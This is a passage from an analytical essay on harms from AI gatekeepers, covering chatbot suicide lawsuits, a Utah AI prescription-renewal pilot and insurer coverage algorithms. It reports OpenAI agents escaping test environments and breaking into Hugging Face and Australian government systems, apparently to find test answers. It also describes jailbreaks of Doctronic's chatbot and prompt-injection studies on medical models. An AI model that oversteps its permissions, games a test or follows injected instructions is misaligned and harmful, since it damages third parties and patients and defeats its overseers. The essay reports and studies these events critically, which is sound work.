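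In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company said that the chatbot had directed the teenager to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it his recurring suicidal thoughts began several years before he used it. The Center lists the case's current status as suit filed, so all of this remains the parties' own account.

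Judges have let similar suits go ahead. In an earlier suit against Character.AI, the maker of another chatbot app, the judge allowed most of the family's claims and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output. In April 2026 a federal court ruled that OpenAI must defend a suit alleging that a man's conversations with ChatGPT led him to kill his mother and himself. As Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Defend Federal Suit Over ChatGPT-Linked Deaths* (2026) explains, the judge had to decide whether a related state-court case displaced the federal one. His ruling therefore does not settle what caused the deaths.

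OpenAI's defence relies on the reader having a history of his own and not being controlled by the model. This is true of Adam Raine, but it does not settle how much the conversations contributed, and someone already in crisis may be least able to reject harmful advice. The alleged flags also make it harder to blame the model alone. If the number of flags rose as the Center says, software around the model had detected the danger, and the company had not arranged an adequate response.

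### Access nobody granted

An agent can do harm even if no person reads its output, because software executes that output. In 2026, agents reached several systems that their developers had never meant them to reach.

The best documented case began with a test of hacking skills. OpenAI (2026) states that the models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, and that it had reduced their tendency to refuse such tasks to measure their full capabilities. The test environment gave the models no direct internet access and let them install software packages only through an internal service. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, used it to reach the internet, and then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, where they expected to find the answers to the test.

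Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, the keys and passwords its services use. The company found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts or the software it publishes. It closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the credentials and informed law enforcement. It did not yet know whose agents had broken in. OpenAI later deactivated the prototype and tightened its test environment, which slowed its research somewhat. It also found that the models had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services.

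When Hugging Face investigated, its staff submitted records of the attack to commercial models for analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor had described the same problem with phishing emails. Hugging Face instead did the analysis on its own computers with GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download. The safeguards had thus hindered the victim, while OpenAI had switched off the corresponding safeguards for the attacking agents.

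A month earlier, one of OpenAI's agents had entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. This agent's task was to research public medical spending, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, so an instruction to hack cannot explain the intrusion. The agent obtained non-public statistics on 18 June, but OpenAI says the agent reached no personal health records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that the company learnt of the breach in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly listed address.

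Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the company has confirmed its agents accessed data on at least five Australian government websites, some of it non-public, and that it has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Kwon agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. In the formula for expected harm, the share of uncaught errors would then have been 100 percent, at least on the victim's side.

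OpenAI now monitors models in real time during training. Kwon told the hearing that this had allowed the company to alert the state of New South Wales to another intrusion within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'*. In November the Australian government announced that it would require AI companies to report such incidents and set up a regulator that can impose significant penalties. It is also considering changes to criminal law for serious misconduct. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged that, until then, a company could decide for itself whether to report an incident.

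Information Age reports that Anthropic's agents have also hacked other organisations' websites. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts. Dave Orr, its head of safeguards, told the Sydney hearing that it had found no breach of Australian government websites, according to KBC.

### Faulty test environments

Someone who thinks the danger lies in the system can reply that these agents got out because people had built or run the test environments badly. In at least one case this is plainly right. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's account of a test by Irregular, a company that evaluates models for OpenAI. Irregular meant to keep the test off the internet, but a misconfiguration left it connected. The testers had also given their fictional target a name that happened to belong to a real website, and the model attacked that website. A person given the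 same assignment might well have attacked it too.

There is evidence of such faults at OpenAI too. In the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the company failed to notice or act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), which cites OpenAI's technical report. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that known control methods would have prevented the incident. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated" and advised Australian organisations to invest more in protecting their websites, which places part of the fault with the portal's owner.

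However, OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face breach was a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and traced the behaviour to more than two months before the attack. The company may have its own reasons for dividing the blame this way, but the harm did depend on both the model and the environment, as it did in the claims office with its better and worse models. A much weaker model in the same test environment would presumably not have discovered the flaw in the package service, and Hugging Face would have been untouched. If theflaw had not existed, agents running on the same model would have had to find another way out or stay inside.

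The reply also uses the word "system" very broadly. A hospital can inspect its own software and permissions, but not a flaw that the software's maker does not know about, or the defences of every website an agent might visit. If the system includes all of these, the danger does lie in the system, but nobody can check all of it.

### Permissions and reach

This is consistent with the claim that a model must be given some means before it can break into a computer. OpenAI's agents could run code and had a large supply of computing power and a narrow connection to other machines. Without these, they could only have written about hacking. OpenAI misjudged how much it had given them. A list of permissions records what a deployer intends an agent to use, but a capable agent can sometimes affect things well beyond that list.

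The formula for expected harm therefore needs another term for agents:

expected harm = harm through granted access + (number of tasks × chance per task of finding and using other access × harm per incident).

In the invented claims office, a model that only drafted letters did £1,000 of harm a year. Suppose the office replaces it with an agent that can also run code on a computer on the same network as the payment server. If the agent breaks into that server once in 100,000 claims, the office can expect one break-in every two years. At £200,000 each, break-ins add £100,000 of harm a year, a hundred times the harm done by the letters. The manager could check every letter without seeing any of this added harm.

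With the new term included, a better model no longer always reduces the harm. A more capable agent may make fewer mistakes in its letters but be more likely to find a way into the payment server, so the total harm can rise. Whether it does depends partly on alignment, since an agent that can find a way in may still not use it.

Many gatekeepers do not need to take this risk. A model that can only return "pay" or "deny" to a fixed form cannot enter another computer. An insurer that also gives the model a web browser to look up treatments has to consider which other websites the model might get into.

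## Health care: an AI system that renews prescriptions in Utah

On 6 January 2026 Utah announced that an AI system made by Doctronic, a New York start-up, would renew prescriptions for people with chronic conditions. No other US state had approved such a programme, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026). Patients cannot get most of the drugs involved without a valid prescription, so the system is a gatekeeper, with authority the state gave it in writing.

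Renewing prescriptions without a licence would normally break state law, but a 2024 law created an office that can suspend particular rules for a company that wants to test AI. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 for twelve months, extendable once by up to twelve more. The state will not penalise either Doctronic for these renewals or a clinician who is named as the prescriber but only relied on the AI and had no contact with the patient. Patients keep their right to sue. Federal law is also an obstacle, but the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports.

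### From the request to the pharmacy

To renew a prescription, a patient opens a web page, which must first disclose that she is dealing with an AI. She proves her identity through an outside verification company and photographs the label of her old prescription or pill bottle. Software reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks the name on the label against her identity. It then queries Surescripts, a network that supplies records of the drugs pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a more recent prescription with a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician with a Utah licence.

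Next, the AI interviews the patient. It confirms the drug, the dose and the condition being treated. It also asks whether the drug still works and about side effects, symptoms, anything else she takes, allergies, and any new illnesses or laboratory tests. It compares her answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends the renewal or refers the case to a physician. The pharmacist can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it back to a Doctronic physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

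The early steps compare what the patient claims with records she did not write. The interview relies almost entirely on her word, as a telephone call with a doctor would. The AI refers medically doubtful cases to a physician instead of rejecting them. But if it cannot read a patient's label or match her name, she gets an apology and an email address for technical support. If her prescription is valid, this is a false denial that no physician sees.

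### Limits and phases

The system may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but only for drugs on a list of about 190. It may not start a new drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances, a legal category that includes opioids such as OxyContin. In a May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) adds that the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The list includes antidepressants, contraceptives, blood thinners and drugs for diabetes and high blood pressure. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

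The agreement sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the AI sends the renewal straight to the pharmacy and a physician reviews it afterwards. From then on, physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month, so at least 90 percent would reach patients without a physician ever reviewing them.

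The first two phases are too small to rule out rare errors. When reviewers find no errors, a common rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the true rate at three divided by the number of cases. If physicians found no dangerous renewal among 250 patients, the true rate could still be about 1.2 percent. After 1,250 patients without one, it could still be 0.24 percent. If Utah then processed 100,000 renewals a year at that rate, 240 would be dangerous, and the monthly samples would contain only 12 to 24 of them. These figures are upper limits, not estimates. State officials say the company must also demonstrate consistent safety before it can leave the first phase.

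### What the public chatbot said

Doctronic also runs a free public chatbot that answers health questions. In January 2026 Mindgard, a London company that sells AI security testing, got it to give dangerous advice. Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reports that the chatbot tripled the usual dose of OxyContin, reclassified methamphetamine as an unrestricted treatment and claimed that COVID-19 vaccines had been suspended. Aaron Portnoy, Mindgard's chief product officer, said such targets were among the easiest he had broken in his career. Mindgard says it contacted Doctronic's support team on 23 January and received an automated message two days later that the issue was resolved. It wrote again on 27 January to say that the flaws remained, and Doctronic's support system closed the ticket again.

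Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's co-chief executive, did not deny that the chatbot had written these things. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, he argues that people can get any chatbot to write unsafe text, but "that text doesn't authorize a prescription". He says the Utah system is built differently, in that it looks up the drug in the patient's records, can renew only what someone has already prescribed, and checks doses against outside databases. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, replied that his company could neither prove nor disprove that another version of the chatbot existed.

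Pavelle is relying on the difference between text and authority, and he is right about OxyContin if the Utah system works as he and the agreement describe. A program that looks up a drug in a fixed list will not find OxyContin there, whatever a chatbot has written. But Mindgard's test provides no evidence either way about that program. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reports on its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that hard stops prevent the unauthorised dispensing of controlled substances. It also reports that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users, but an attacker is not a typical user.

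The fixed limits also leave a gap unrelated to opioids. Suppose a woman takes lisinopril, a blood pressure drug on the list that can injure a fetus, and has recently become pregnant. She is renewing an existing prescription at the same dose, so her request passes every lookup. Only the interview or, in the first phase, the physician can stop the renewal. The AI might fail to ask the right question or misunderstand her answer. Few people would attack the system to get lisinopril, and Pavelle doubts there is a large black market for statins, which lower cholesterol. For the drugs on this list, ordinary mistakes are probably a bigger danger than manipulation.

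Doctronic has another AI layer, which it calls a guardian, that monitors conversations for risky behaviour and medical emergencies. The guardian might catch such a mistake, but it might also miss the same things as the first system, a risk McDermid and colleagues warned about with models trained on the same data.

### Notes that clinicians read

Most of Mindgard's manipulations affected only a single chat session, but SC Media reports an exception involving SOAP notes, standard clinical records that set out a patient's complaint, the findings, an assessment and a plan. Doctronic's chatbot can summarise a conversation in a SOAP note, and Mindgard showed that such a note could contain the tripled OxyContin dose and then go to a human clinician for approval.

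This channel matters most for Doctronic's national service, where a patient can go from the chatbot to a video visit with a doctor for $39. Pavelle told Axios that outside Utah's programme, too, a licensed physician reviews every prescription before authorising it. The physician can question the patient, but may also assume that the note accurately records what the patient said. The physician's review then depends partly on the output it is supposed to check. Pavelle responds that controlled substances are excluded whatever a note contains. This exclusion covers OxyContin, but it doesn't protect against a note that misstates the dose of an ordinary heart drug.

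### What the reviewing physicians found

In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases and referred the other 28 percent to a physician, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Physicians agreed with 91 percent of the recommended renewals and considered 69 percent of the referrals appropriate. For every 100 requests, that works out roughly as follows:

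| What the AI did | Physician agreed | Physician disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (72) | 66 | 6, where the physician wanted more information |
| Referred the case (28) | 19 | 9, where the physician thought the AI overcautious |

The six cases in which a physician wanted more information matter most for safety, because in the later phases the AI would have sent those renewals directly to the pharmacy. But a physician who asks for another laboratory result does not necessarily think the renewal would do harm. About three months into the pilot, the state said it had received no reports of serious safety incidents. In its own analyses, Doctronic had rated the disagreements up to that point as minor-to-moderate risk at worst.

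The 91 percent figure is difficult to interpret because the physicians based their judgement on information that the AI had gathered. If that information leaves out that a patient has been fainting, a physician who reads it will probably agree with the AI, and their shared mistake will count as a success. MedCity News points out that the reviewers are also Doctronic's employees. Even two independent doctors would not agree on every renewal, so the figure can't be judged good or bad without a comparison with ordinary practice.

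High agreement also doesn't show that the system can resist attack. The patients in the pilot presumably wanted their usual pills and had no reason to mislead anyone. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) makes this objection to an earlier study, which covered urgent care rather than renewals and found that Doctronic's treatment plans matched those of clinicians in 99.2 percent of 500 cases. Both of Doctronic's chief executives were among that study's authors.

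### The request for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state, learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April, eleven of its fourteen members signed a letter recommending that the state suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that clinicians use renewals to adjust the dose, check for side effects and new drug interactions, and ask whether the medicine still works, so a renewal is more than a clerical task. Without that assessment, they wrote, a patient may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

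Two state officials, Mark Steinagel and Zach Boyd, refused the next day. Their reply, the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), explains that a physician was still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch. The officials invited the board to review the pilot's data and future proposals, but complained in a footnote that the board should have deliberated in a public meeting.

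Their main reason for refusing applies only to the first phase. The board objected to renewals without a physician's judgement, and the third phase would allow these for most patients, so the reply only postponed the disagreement. The American Medical Association and the Utah Academy of Family Physicians have also objected. The Next Web observes that physicians' groups are sometimes self-interested when AI might reduce demand for their services, but this does not make their concern about safeguards wrong.

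### What the AI cannot see

In the May memorandum, Boyd's office also considered the criticism that the AI makes its recommendations without the patient's full health record. Surescripts can show that a pharmacy dispensed a drug, but it does not reliably show the patient's kidney function, blood pressure, new diagnoses or a specialist's recent decision to stop the drug. The office acknowledged that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

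It replied that patients often get renewals from people who know no more about them than the system does. Utah pharmacists may already supply an emergency refill based on dispensing records, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients they have never met, and busy clinics approve refills with little individual review. It conceded that the comparison is imperfect because a pharmacist may know the customer and talk to her face to face. It also argued that the list already excludes the drugs for which a full record would matter most. That is doubtful, because the same memorandum names kidney tests as relevant to metformin, a diabetes drug, and liver tests as relevant to statins. Both drugs are on the list attached to the agreement.

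The office decided against requiring access to health records, partly because about 22 percent of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. Instead it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or accept a free video appointment, and note why any patients decline. It also proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would have to answer questions about bleeding before each refill, have current laboratory results on file and see a physician regularly. Clinical experts had vetted the list before the launch, so members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards, in their later criticism, evidently found risks that those experts had accepted or missed.

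The office also found a problem with Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals in the pilot. TechTarget cites a commentary by Michelle Mello of Stanford, who finds the state's contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients.

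### Patients who go without

Making renewals harder to get also leads to deaths. Published estimates link about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30 percent of the problem to the renewal process, according to The Next Web. If the same share applied to deaths, renewals would account for 37,500 a year nationally and about 375 in Utah, which has roughly one percent of the population. This system could surely prevent far fewer. The 30 percent is the company's own estimate, the same share may not apply to deaths, and some of these patients need drugs not on the list.

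Let *g* be the share of users who would otherwise have run out of their medicine, *G* the harm of such a gap, *u* the share who receive an unsafe renewal that nobody catches, and *U* the harm of that. The system prevents more harm than it causes when

*g* × *G* > *u* × *U*.

If one user in fifty would have run out of medication without the system and one in five hundred receives an unsafe renewal, the system does more good than harm unless an unsafe renewal is at least ten times as bad as a gap in treatment. That comparison depends on the drug, since a gap in a blood thinner can lead to a stroke, while a gap in an allergy tablet can lead to a runny nose. A user who would have seen her doctor in time anyway gains only convenience, so she does not count towards *g*. Nobody yet knows how large *g* is in Utah. In its update on the first three months, the state said it had no robust evidence of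 benefits, because it had scheduled most measurements of them for later phases.

### More pilots

In October 2026, physicians were still approving every renewal that Doctronic's AI recommended, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a report on the Hungarian news site Origo. The agreement limits the first phase to 250 patients, so the phase may have lasted this long because of slow demand, the state's caution or both.

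The state nevertheless announced three more pilots on 5 October, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). August AI will renew existing prescriptions, as Doctronic does. Expect Fitness will draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems, and physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health's app will score the severity of acne from photographs of the patient's face and issue prescriptions, including first-time ones, for creams and other topical drugs. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that Utah has also signed framework agreements with two large health systems, Intermountain Health and University of Utah Health, so that they can test AI tools.

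The state seems to have learned from the first pilot. August AI starts with about 148 drugs, and its programme has outside evaluators, clearer terms on liability and better access to health records, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Nolla Health may move to lighter review only if physicians agree with at least 95 percent of its prescriptions and it never misses a case that it should have stopped. Doctronic's 91 percent would fall short, although the two companies may measure agreement differently.

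Within nine months, Utah went from letting AI renew old prescriptions to letting it write new ones, though only for acne. Mello had warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor significantly changes a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again. Utah's expansion is a milder case, because each company needed its own agreement and starts with physicians or therapists reviewing everything.

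### Medical models under attack

Nolla Health's app has to assess photographs from patients, and an image can contain instructions to a model just as text can. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, tested this with 18 medical images, including scans, skin photographs and tissue samples, each showing a confirmed cancer. In 594 attacks on four models, the researchers added an instruction to ignore the cancer, sometimes in lettering too faint or small for a person to notice easily. The table shows how often the models missed the cancer.

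| Model | Missed without an attack | Missed with an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 35% | 70% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 22% | 89% |
| Reka Core | 41% | 92% |

The researchers then had a second copy of each model look for malicious content and correct the first answer. This did not protect Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o or Reka Core. Instructions to behave ethically did help Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reducing the attacks' success rate from 64.8 to 27.8 percent. Even without an attack, however, these 2024 models missed between a sixth and two fifths of conspicuous cancers, which made them unfit for the task.

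In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested written advice from three small commercial models. They wrote twelve scenarios, such as a pregnant woman with nausea or a patient with a tension headache, and ran each on every model three times with a planted instruction and three times without one. The models gave the unsafe recommendation in 102 of the 108 conversations with the planted instruction (94.4 percent) and in 4 of the 108 without it. Two turns later, 75 of the conversations with the planted instruction still contained the unsafe recommendation. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave it every time the instruction was present. Claude 3 Haiku did not give it in six of its 36 such conversations, including all three in which the instruction promoted thalidomide, a drug known to cause birth defects.

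The 94.4 percent success rate includes mistakes that differ greatly in seriousness. In five scenarios the attack promoted red ginseng, a herbal remedy, and in others oxycodone or thalidomide. Lee and colleagues also report that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 conversations with the highest potential for harm and in 42 of 45 in the next category. Their list of scenarios implies 45 conversations in the highest category and 36 in the next, so they seem to have swapped the two results, which doesn't affect the overall rate.

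In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, five times each. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug every time, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so four times. Fifteen conversations about one drug are not enough to establish how often such attacks succeed. Developers have also since released models that resist prompt injection much better in general tests. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a review published in October 2026, still lists prompt injection among the threats to health systems and recommends several layers of defence.

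Utah's limits would have blocked every drug in these scenarios, because each would have been a new prescription. But the test of the larger models assumed that malicious software in the patient's browser altered her message on its way to the model. Such software could also change a patient's answer from "I have been bleeding" to "no bleeding", and even a model immune to prompt injection might then renew her blood thinner.

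## Insurance: algorithms that decide what care is paid for

An insurer's software can harm patients even when nobody attacks it and it contains no language model. Some of the most disputed programs in American health insurance only compare codes or look up similar past patients. They matter because the insurer's decision determines who pays, and few people can afford weeks in a nursing facility without coverage.

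### From request to appeal

Insurers judge care at two points. *Prior authorisation* comes before treatment. The Medicare Rights Center's *Medicare Advantage Plans Often Inappropriately Deny Access to Skilled Nursing Care* defines it as a restriction requiring patients to get advance approval, usually through a doctor, for the plan to cover a service. *Claims review* comes after treatment, when the insurer decides whether to pay the bill.

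Most of the evidence comes from Medicare, the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over. In traditional Medicare the government pays hospitals and doctors directly, but in Medicare Advantage it pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member, so the insurer gains when it spends less on care. KFF, a health policy research organisation, counts nearly 53 million prior authorisation decisions in Medicare Advantage in 2024.

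A doctor submits a request for coverage through a web portal or by fax, and software applies a rule or a prediction to it. One model that UnitedHealthcare tested in 2021 approved some requests automatically and set others aside for staff. According to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), the model's decisions took into account how often the insurer already denied that service, the potential for fraud and waste, and the money saved by not paying a person to review the request. A nurse or doctor then approves or denies the requests set aside. After a denial, the patient can appeal to the insurer and, in Medicare Advantage, to an outside reviewer, but in the meantime she has to wait for the care, go without it or pay for it herself.

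The three largest Medicare Advantage insurers (UnitedHealthcare, Humana and CVS) told the subcommittee that their automation can only approve requests and that a person makes every denial. A program that only approves can still affect denials. In UnitedHealthcare's tests, reviewers who used the model finished faster and denied more. In its minutes, the company attributed the additional denials to evidence against coverage that the original review had missed. That may be correct, but reviewers may also be quicker to refuse a request that software has already singled out.

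### nH Predict

After a stroke or a fall, many older patients move from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for a few weeks of nursing and therapy. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum bought in 2020, has a program called nH Predict that forecasts how many days of care such a patient will need. The program compares the patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, an article in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers.

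The Senate subcommittee obtained a forecast for a patient who entered a nursing facility on 3 June 2019. The forecast was 16.6 days, based on "similar patients". According to the patient's lawyer, naviHealth denied further coverage on the 17th day.

A forecast that is right on average can still be a bad limit on coverage. Suppose five similar patients had needed stays of 8, 10, 12, 18 and 35 days, an average of 16.6. An insurer that stopped paying at the average would cut off two of the five, one of them before she was halfway through her stay. Past stays may also reflect what insurers would pay for rather than what patients needed, a flaw similar to the one in the sepsis tool's data.

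UnitedHealth maintains that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It told the subcommittee that an internal presentation was wrong if it suggested that the algorithm decided who could enter a nursing facility. But a forecast has authority if staff may not depart from it. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that naviHealth's internal documents set a 2023 target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the forecast, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. For a forecast of 16.6 days, 1 percent is about four hours. If the target applied to averages over many patients, staff had more room in any single case but still had to offset long stays with short ones.

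The subcommittee also obtained UnitedHealthcare's denial rates for requests to admit Medicare Advantage patients to three kinds of facility.

| Year | All three kinds | Skilled nursing facilities | Inpatient rehabilitation | Long-term acute care hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 8.7% | 1.4% | 43.6% | 53.7% |
| 2020 | 10.9% | 4.1% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| 2021 | 16.3% | 7.3% | 55.4% | 69.2% |
| 2022 | 22.7% | 12.6% | 71.4% | 83.7% |

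Over the same period, the company's denial rate for all kinds of care rose only from 7.3 to 7.6 percent. The steepest rise came as naviHealth took over this work, but the table does not measure the effect of nH Predict, which UnitedHealth says played no part in admission decisions. Press reports dispute that account. CVS denied 19.7 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in 2022, more than UnitedHealthcare did, though its rate had hardly changed since 2019. Humana had been a naviHealth customer since 2017 but denied only 6.3 percent. By June 2024 its rate had reached 13.5 percent, according to a letter in the Office of Senator Blumenthal's *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*.

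### The Lokken lawsuit

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old man from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in the spring of 2022. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. In November 2023 his estate became the lead plaintiff in a suit against UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota. The plaintiffs allege that the company used the nH Predict algorithm to cut off care and knew that few patients would appeal.

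In February 2025 the judge let part of the suit go ahead (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*). According to Chipman and Graham's *AI in insurance coverage decisions* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which stated that clinicians would make coverage decisions. On that theory, using even a perfectly accurate program could breach the promise that a clinician would decide, so the accuracy of the forecasts is not the main issue.

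On 9 March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over a wide range of documents, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Law360 reports that these include records on whether the company designed nH Predict to override doctors' judgment. UnitedHealth then asked to add a defence that generally bars damages that would in effect change a regulator-approved price. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) objected that the deadline had passed more than a year earlier. The magistrate judge allowed the change on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to present their experts, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Minute Entry* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether nH Predict had led to wrongful denials.

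### What appeals can and cannot measure

The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a 90 percent error rate comes from the suit. The figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. According to the suit, about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. At those rates, 10,000 denials would lead to 20 appeals and 18 reversals, and the other 9,980 would never be checked on appeal.

Patients in Medicare Advantage seem to appeal more often than that. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), a report by the US health department's inspector general, covers requests for skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of those denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of the appealed denials. Of every 100 denials, about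 17 were reversed, one was upheld on appeal and 82 were never appealed. If every reversal corrected a mistake, anywhere from 17 to 99 percent of the denials could have been wrong.

Narrowing that range requires a random sample of denials, including those that nobody appealed. The inspector general examined such a sample of Medicare Advantage denials from 2019 and found that 13 percent of them should have been approved. That figure covers all kinds of care, so it does not give the error rate for nursing facilities. It is far below the reversal rate among appeals, which HEALTH CARE un-covered reports was more than 80 percent across Medicare Advantage in 2023. People with strong cases, energetic relatives or a doctor who knows the rules are presumably more likely to appeal, though some patients with equally strong cases may be too ill to try.

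A reversal rate also depends on how readily the insurer concedes. *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, published by Becker's, reports that UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 percent of its nursing-facility denials that were appealed. Either nearly all of those denials were wrong, or the company concedes to almost anyone who appeals, so that whether a patient it has denied gets covered depends mainly on their ability to appeal. For inpatient rehabilitation, the AHA, the hospitals' trade association, reports that insurers reversed 43 percent of appealed denials, with rates at individual companies ranging from 14 to 86 percent. Insurers also sometimes reverse a denial because the doctor has sent a missing document, and the original denial may have been reasonable without it.

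These rates combine the software's output with the work of the clinicians who signed the denials, and they leave out false approvals, so none of them is a program's error rate. The insurers' association AHIP, quoted by Connole, objects that the inspector general's reports ignore wide variations in the cost and quality of care after a hospital stay. Those variations may justify checking requests carefully, but they do not explain why insurers reverse nearly every nursing-facility denial that someone challenges.

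The inspector general found that naviHealth handled half of all the nursing-facility requests and denied 14 percent of those, compared with 11 percent for insurers that reviewed requests themselves and 9 percent for other contractors. Insurers later reversed 97 percent of naviHealth's appealed denials. The comparison of denial rates does not adjust for differences between patients, and it reflects naviHealth's staff and instructions as well as its software.

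### PxDx

Cigna's system, PxDx, is simpler than nH Predict. It flags bills on which the procedure and diagnosis codes are not a combination Cigna accepts, and a company doctor then signs the denials. Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them* repeats a former Cigna doctor's description of the work: "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time." ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to deny more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, without opening the patients' files. One medical director denied about 60,000 claims in one month.

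At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. This speed shows that the doctor's signature was not an independent check. It does not prove that the denials were wrong, since a computer can instantly find a real coding error in a claim. In the formula for expected harm, the share of errors not caught was the share the code list missed, minus the share patients corrected on appeal.

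According to The Hospitalist, Cigna responds that it uses the technology to verify the coding of standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The patients had already been treated, so a wrong denial left them with an unexpected bill rather than without care. Each error is therefore less harmful than a refused nursing stay, but patients may be less likely to contest a small bill, and small sums add up over 300,000 claims. Members of Cigna's plans sued in California, alleging that the company broke a state duty to review claims thoroughly and fairly. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that they asked the court in October 2026 to approve a class of three million people.

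### Why false denials can persist

An insurer has more financial reason to look for false approvals, which cost it money, than for false denials, which save it money. Unless the patient appeals, a false denial looks the same in the insurer's accounts as a correct one.

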